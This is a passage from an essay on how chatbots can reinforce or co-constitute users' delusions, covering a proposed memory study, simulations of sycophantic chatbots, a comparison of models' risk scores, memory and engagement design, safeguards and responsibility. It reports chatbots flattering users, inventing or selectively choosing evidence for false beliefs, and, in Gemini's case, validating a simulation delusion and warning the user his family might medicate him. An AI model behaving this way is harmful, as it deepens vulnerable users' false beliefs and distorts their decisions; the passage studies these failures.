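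After six weeks, all the volunteers would lose access to the chatbot, but half of each chatbot group would receive a printed copy of their conversations. The researchers would test everyone's memory just before access ended, the next day and a month later. The printed copy would help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of losing encouragement, since it would restore the details but not the chatbot's replies to new doubts. As with the closed account, Rupert could accept either result, so the experiment would test the claim about degrees of integration but not the claim about constitution.

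Self-narratives would need a separate measure. Volunteers could write an account of a recent disagreement at the start, after six weeks, and a month after losing access to the chatbot. Raters who didn't know which group each volunteer was in would note which events the volunteer included, how they connected them and whom they blamed. These are roughly the steps at which Osler thinks a listener can influence a story. If an account changed over the six weeks and then changed back, that would suggest the new version had depended on the chatbot, while a lasting change would suggest the person had made it their own.

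Such a study would have to be large. Several of the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found were about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people per group

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. About 16 per cent of chatbot users dropped out of the three-week study, so each group would need to start with around 465. Comparing people with and without a printed copy would take more.

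The researchers would also have to undo any false memories they had created. In the conspiracy experiments an immediate correction worked, but here the errors would concern people's own lives and would have had weeks to settle. The researchers could give each volunteer back the forms they had filled in each evening, with the errors marked, and check some weeks later whether the corrections had lasted.

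## What the framework implies for safeguards and responsibility

Researchers who plant a false memory can correct it when the study ends, but nobody is responsible for doing the same for someone using a chatbot at home. If Osler is right that a delusion can depend on both the person and the chatbot, there are several ways to intervene. Developers can change the chatbot, and families and clinicians can change the user's surroundings. Users and developers can also change the connection between user and chatbot, for example by limiting what the chatbot remembers.

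### Changing the chatbot

A more truthful chatbot would not send LLM-Otto to a museum that doesn't exist. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how far truthfulness would protect people from their own mistaken ideas. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, and she updates her confidence by the rules of probability. Each piece of evidence has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth. When it replies sycophantically, the chatbot gives her whatever supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

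She doesn't know this, so each piece of evidence for the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Once these pieces outnumber the rest by 12, she is more than 99 per cent sure of the false claim (1.5¹² ≈ 130, and 99 per cent confidence means odds of 99 to 1). This happened in about half of the simulations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic.

A chatbot that could not invent evidence misled fewer users, but it could still choose which truths to report. At least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the false claim 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40 per cent for a piece picked at random. Warning the user about flattery also helped. She soon saw through a chatbot that flattered her in nearly every reply, but one that did so half the time could still mislead her. Chandra and colleagues suspect that even a warned user finds selective truths harder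 to detect than inventions. Banning invention also would not correct a one-sided account of a break-up, because the user supplies all the evidence.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate false beliefs, which suggests that less friendly chatbots might be safer. But a warm chatbot can also resist a delusion, as Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. One of the researchers played Lee, an isolated and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models this conversation as if it were their own, followed by further messages from Lee. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and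 for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

| Model (tested December 2025) | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer delusional history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

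Claude was at its warmest with the full history, when its safety score was still high. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models and among the riskiest. These results are consistent with those of Rocher and colleagues, who trained existing models to be warmer, because Nicholls and colleagues compared finished products, and some of the developers had also trained their models to handle delusions.

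Gemini's replies show how a safeguard can prevent one harmful act and leave the delusion intact. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but on the grounds that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. If Lee had decided that Gemini was wrong about the simulation, he would have lost his reason to take them.

### Changing the connection

Starting a new chat is the simplest way to interrupt a shared delusion. It would have helped with GPT-4o, whose average risk score was 0.77 with no history and 2.12 with the full history. With GPT-5.2 it could have done harm by removing the evidence that something was wrong. Given no history, GPT-5.2 offered Lee perceptual tests of whether he was in a simulation, but after 50 turns it refused to, because his interpretations were becoming fixed.

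A chatbot that has endorsed a false idea can also try to recover within the same conversation. GPT-5.2 told Lee that it should have redirected him earlier, and apologised. Nicholls and colleagues think that admitting a mistake may keep the user from feeling betrayed by the change, but Lee is fictional, so they could not test this. The reply does show that a chatbot need not keep defending its earlier statements, as the chatbots in the chat logs tended to do. But the study used one invented conversation and usually one reply per prompt. Using real transcripts, *DelusionEval* found that a longer history made the later GPT-5.4 slightly more likely to write delusional content.

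If the chatbot has a memory, a new chat may not be a fresh start. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a stored belief or personal detail shifts an answer towards the user's views when it should have no effect. In *OP-Bench* (2026), replies contained more deferential and agreeable wording when memory was on. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, though not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it built poor profiles.

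Switching memory off would also take away what makes LLM-Otto's chatbot useful to him. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends that researchers test filters on what a system stores and measure how much useful personalisation remains. Such a filter could record who made a claim. "The user believes her mother has hidden a fortune" is a safer note than "The user's mother has hidden a fortune", because the chatbot would not start the next conversation by treating the fortune as real.

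Breaks are another option. Hudon and Stip list long, late-night and solitary use among the risk factors that people could probably change. A break at night might have helped Ms. A simply by letting her sleep. Osler told Nautilus that she saw "signs of hope" in Californian proposals for time limits, usage flags and age restrictions. There is little direct evidence that any of these measures prevents delusions, and an enforced break could distress someone who depends on a chatbot for company.

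### Changing the user's surroundings

In *Delusions by design*, a 2025 preprint later revised and published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Morrin and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, people with psychotic disorders write instructions for their chatbot while they are well, ideally with a clinician. As Sapatkin (2025) explains in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, the instructions could list the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and give the chatbot permission to step in gently if any of these return. Patients could also write a message to themselves for the chatbot to show them when they seem unsure what is real.

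The proposals also include regular check-ins, advance statements about what should happen in a relapse, and rules for when to involve other people. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to ask routinely about AI use, and they want mental health services to explain its risks and benefits to families.

These measures would make good use of a closely integrated chatbot. An advance instruction would let someone whose judgement has changed act on what they knew earlier, as Otto's notebook does for him. Unlike an ordinary stored memory, it would come from a time when the person was well and had help deciding what to write.

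Ms. A could have written such a plan after her first episode, but Eugene Torres, who by his own account had no psychiatric history, would have had no reason to. A patient could also delete the instructions or switch to another chatbot, which is one reason to involve the family. The plan is still an unproven proposal, and Morrin and colleagues call for urgent trials designed with patients and clinicians.

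A chatbot can make a user more or less likely to involve other people. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 instead drafted one saying that he was frightened and needed support. Gemini also refused to write the letter, but warned him that his family might try to have him medicated.

### What a chatbot cannot check

Osler doubts that fact-checking and less sycophancy will be enough, because much of private life goes unrecorded and much of what people say about themselves is interpretation. A chatbot that questioned everything would also be useless. In the Nautilus interview she imagines telling Claude that she is nervous about a presentation and getting the reply, "Are you sure you're nervous? Have you checked your calendar?"

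By late 2026 the joke was slightly out of date, because assistants such as ChatGPT could read a user's files and connected apps. The table shows how this kind of access applies to Osler's examples.

| What the user says | What mail, calendar and files could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| I went to Tate Modern last week | A ticket for Tate Britain instead | Whether the user went anywhere, if there was no booking |
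| I have a presentation tomorrow | An invitation from a colleague | Whether there is good reason to be nervous |
| My mother is hiding a fortune in Switzerland | Any letters from a bank or lawyer | Whether the fortune exists |
| My partner was to blame for the break-up | Messages from both people | Who was to blame |
| I am a kind person | How the user writes to friends | How the friends feel about it |

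Access to records therefore weakens Osler's first reason but hardly affects the second. Even where there are facts to find, access has limits. People write their own calendar entries and half of their correspondence, so a search may return the user's own account in another form. And someone who believes in a secret fortune would expect to find no trace of it, so a search that finds nothing might not change their mind.

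However, a chatbot doesn't always need to check a claim to question it. Claude and GPT-5.2 had no access to Lee's life, but they responded to what he had written, including his growing certainty and his plans to act on it. Osler's argument is therefore strongest for plausible private stories, such as the break-up, and weaker for the bizarre beliefs found in many severe cases. Even with a plausible story, a chatbot could say that it has heard only one side, and it could save this for when the user is about to act, such as before drafting a letter to a lawyer.

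### Commercial pressure

Osler also doubts that companies want to discourage the personal conversations that bring users back. According to Live Science, she argues that most generative AI profits from user engagement, so a less sycophantic chatbot would earn less. She expects advertising to make matters worse, because it would bring third parties into intimate conversations and users would gradually stop noticing it.

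Osler's main evidence is that OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier again after users complained about GPT-5. But a model can become friendlier without becoming more likely to endorse delusions. According to Nicholls and colleagues, OpenAI restored some warmth in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 while strengthening the safeguards, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest risk score in their test. OpenAI also reported that its models had become better at handling emotional over-reliance, one of the habits Osler thinks companies have reason to encourage. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 encouraged delusions much less often than the previous generation of its models.

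xAI released Grok 4.1 in the same period, and it was the riskiest model in the test. Companies under similar commercial pressure have evidently made different choices, so the pressure doesn't determine the result.

Osler's argument holds up better for ordinary personal use. She quotes OpenAI's promise that "the more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes", and the memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 extend the same idea. Users can turn memory off, but neither company has tried to make its chatbot less personal. Both have worked on alarming conversations while making it easier to return to other conversations. A user with a flattering but inaccurate view of a family argument is unlikely to trigger a safeguard against psychosis.

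### Who is answerable for a distributed delusion

A delusion can be spread over a person and a chatbot without the chatbot sharing the blame. Osler's description of the chatbot Sarai as a "willing co-conspirator" suggests shared blame, but a conspirator needs a will, and by Osler's own account Sarai only seemed like another person. The court sentenced Chail, the only one of the two who could be sentenced.

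Something can be part of a process without being responsible for the result. If Hutchins's ship ran aground partly because of a faulty compass, the compass would be part of the navigation team's system, but nobody would blame it, because it can't foresee or prevent an accident. People are responsible for what they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, so an inquiry would ask who made the compass, who should have checked it and whether anyone ignored a warning.

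The same questions apply to users. Someone who leaves out their own bad behaviour when describing a quarrel has some responsibility for the resulting story, even if they didn't mean to mislead the chatbot. Someone in a psychotic episode may have very little. Even if a company is seriously at fault, that doesn't excuse a user who planned a crime, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount divided between them.

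Nielsen and Osler argue that developers should answer for their design choices. Companies decide on a chatbot's tone, persona, what it remembers and how it responds. If they know that emotional attachment and constant affirmation keep people using it, and they optimise for engagement anyway, they are making decisions that could affect users' mental health. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that memory and interpersonal manner affect how much weight people give to what a chatbot tells them, which is a reason to think these settings matter.

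A company can be partly answerable for a harm without being its only cause. It could point out in its defence that Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots often cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable, and that the review *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* likewise describes an interaction between the person, the platform and the circumstances. But if the company knows that some of its users are vulnerable, it can take them into account in its design, as the makers of medicine bottles do with children.

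The comparison of models strengthens this case because it suggests that some of the harm was avoidable. Nicholls and colleagues call GPT-4o's failures "failures of foresight", since OpenAI released it before the problem was widely known. They judge xAI more harshly for releasing Grok 4.1 after the risks had been documented, and argue that developers should now match the safer models. This is a reasonable standard for future designs, but blame for a past case also depends on whether a safer chatbot would have made a difference to that particular person.

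None of this requires the chatbot to be part of anyone's mind, so Rupert could accept all of it. But close integration affects what a company owes its users when it changes or withdraws a product. Nielsen and Osler mention people who grieved after an update altered their AI companion. LLM-Otto would lose the records he relies on if a paywall cut him off from his old conversations. A company that encourages this kind of reliance should let people take their records with them and give clear notice of changes, which for someone with Otto's memory impairment would require more than an email about new terms.
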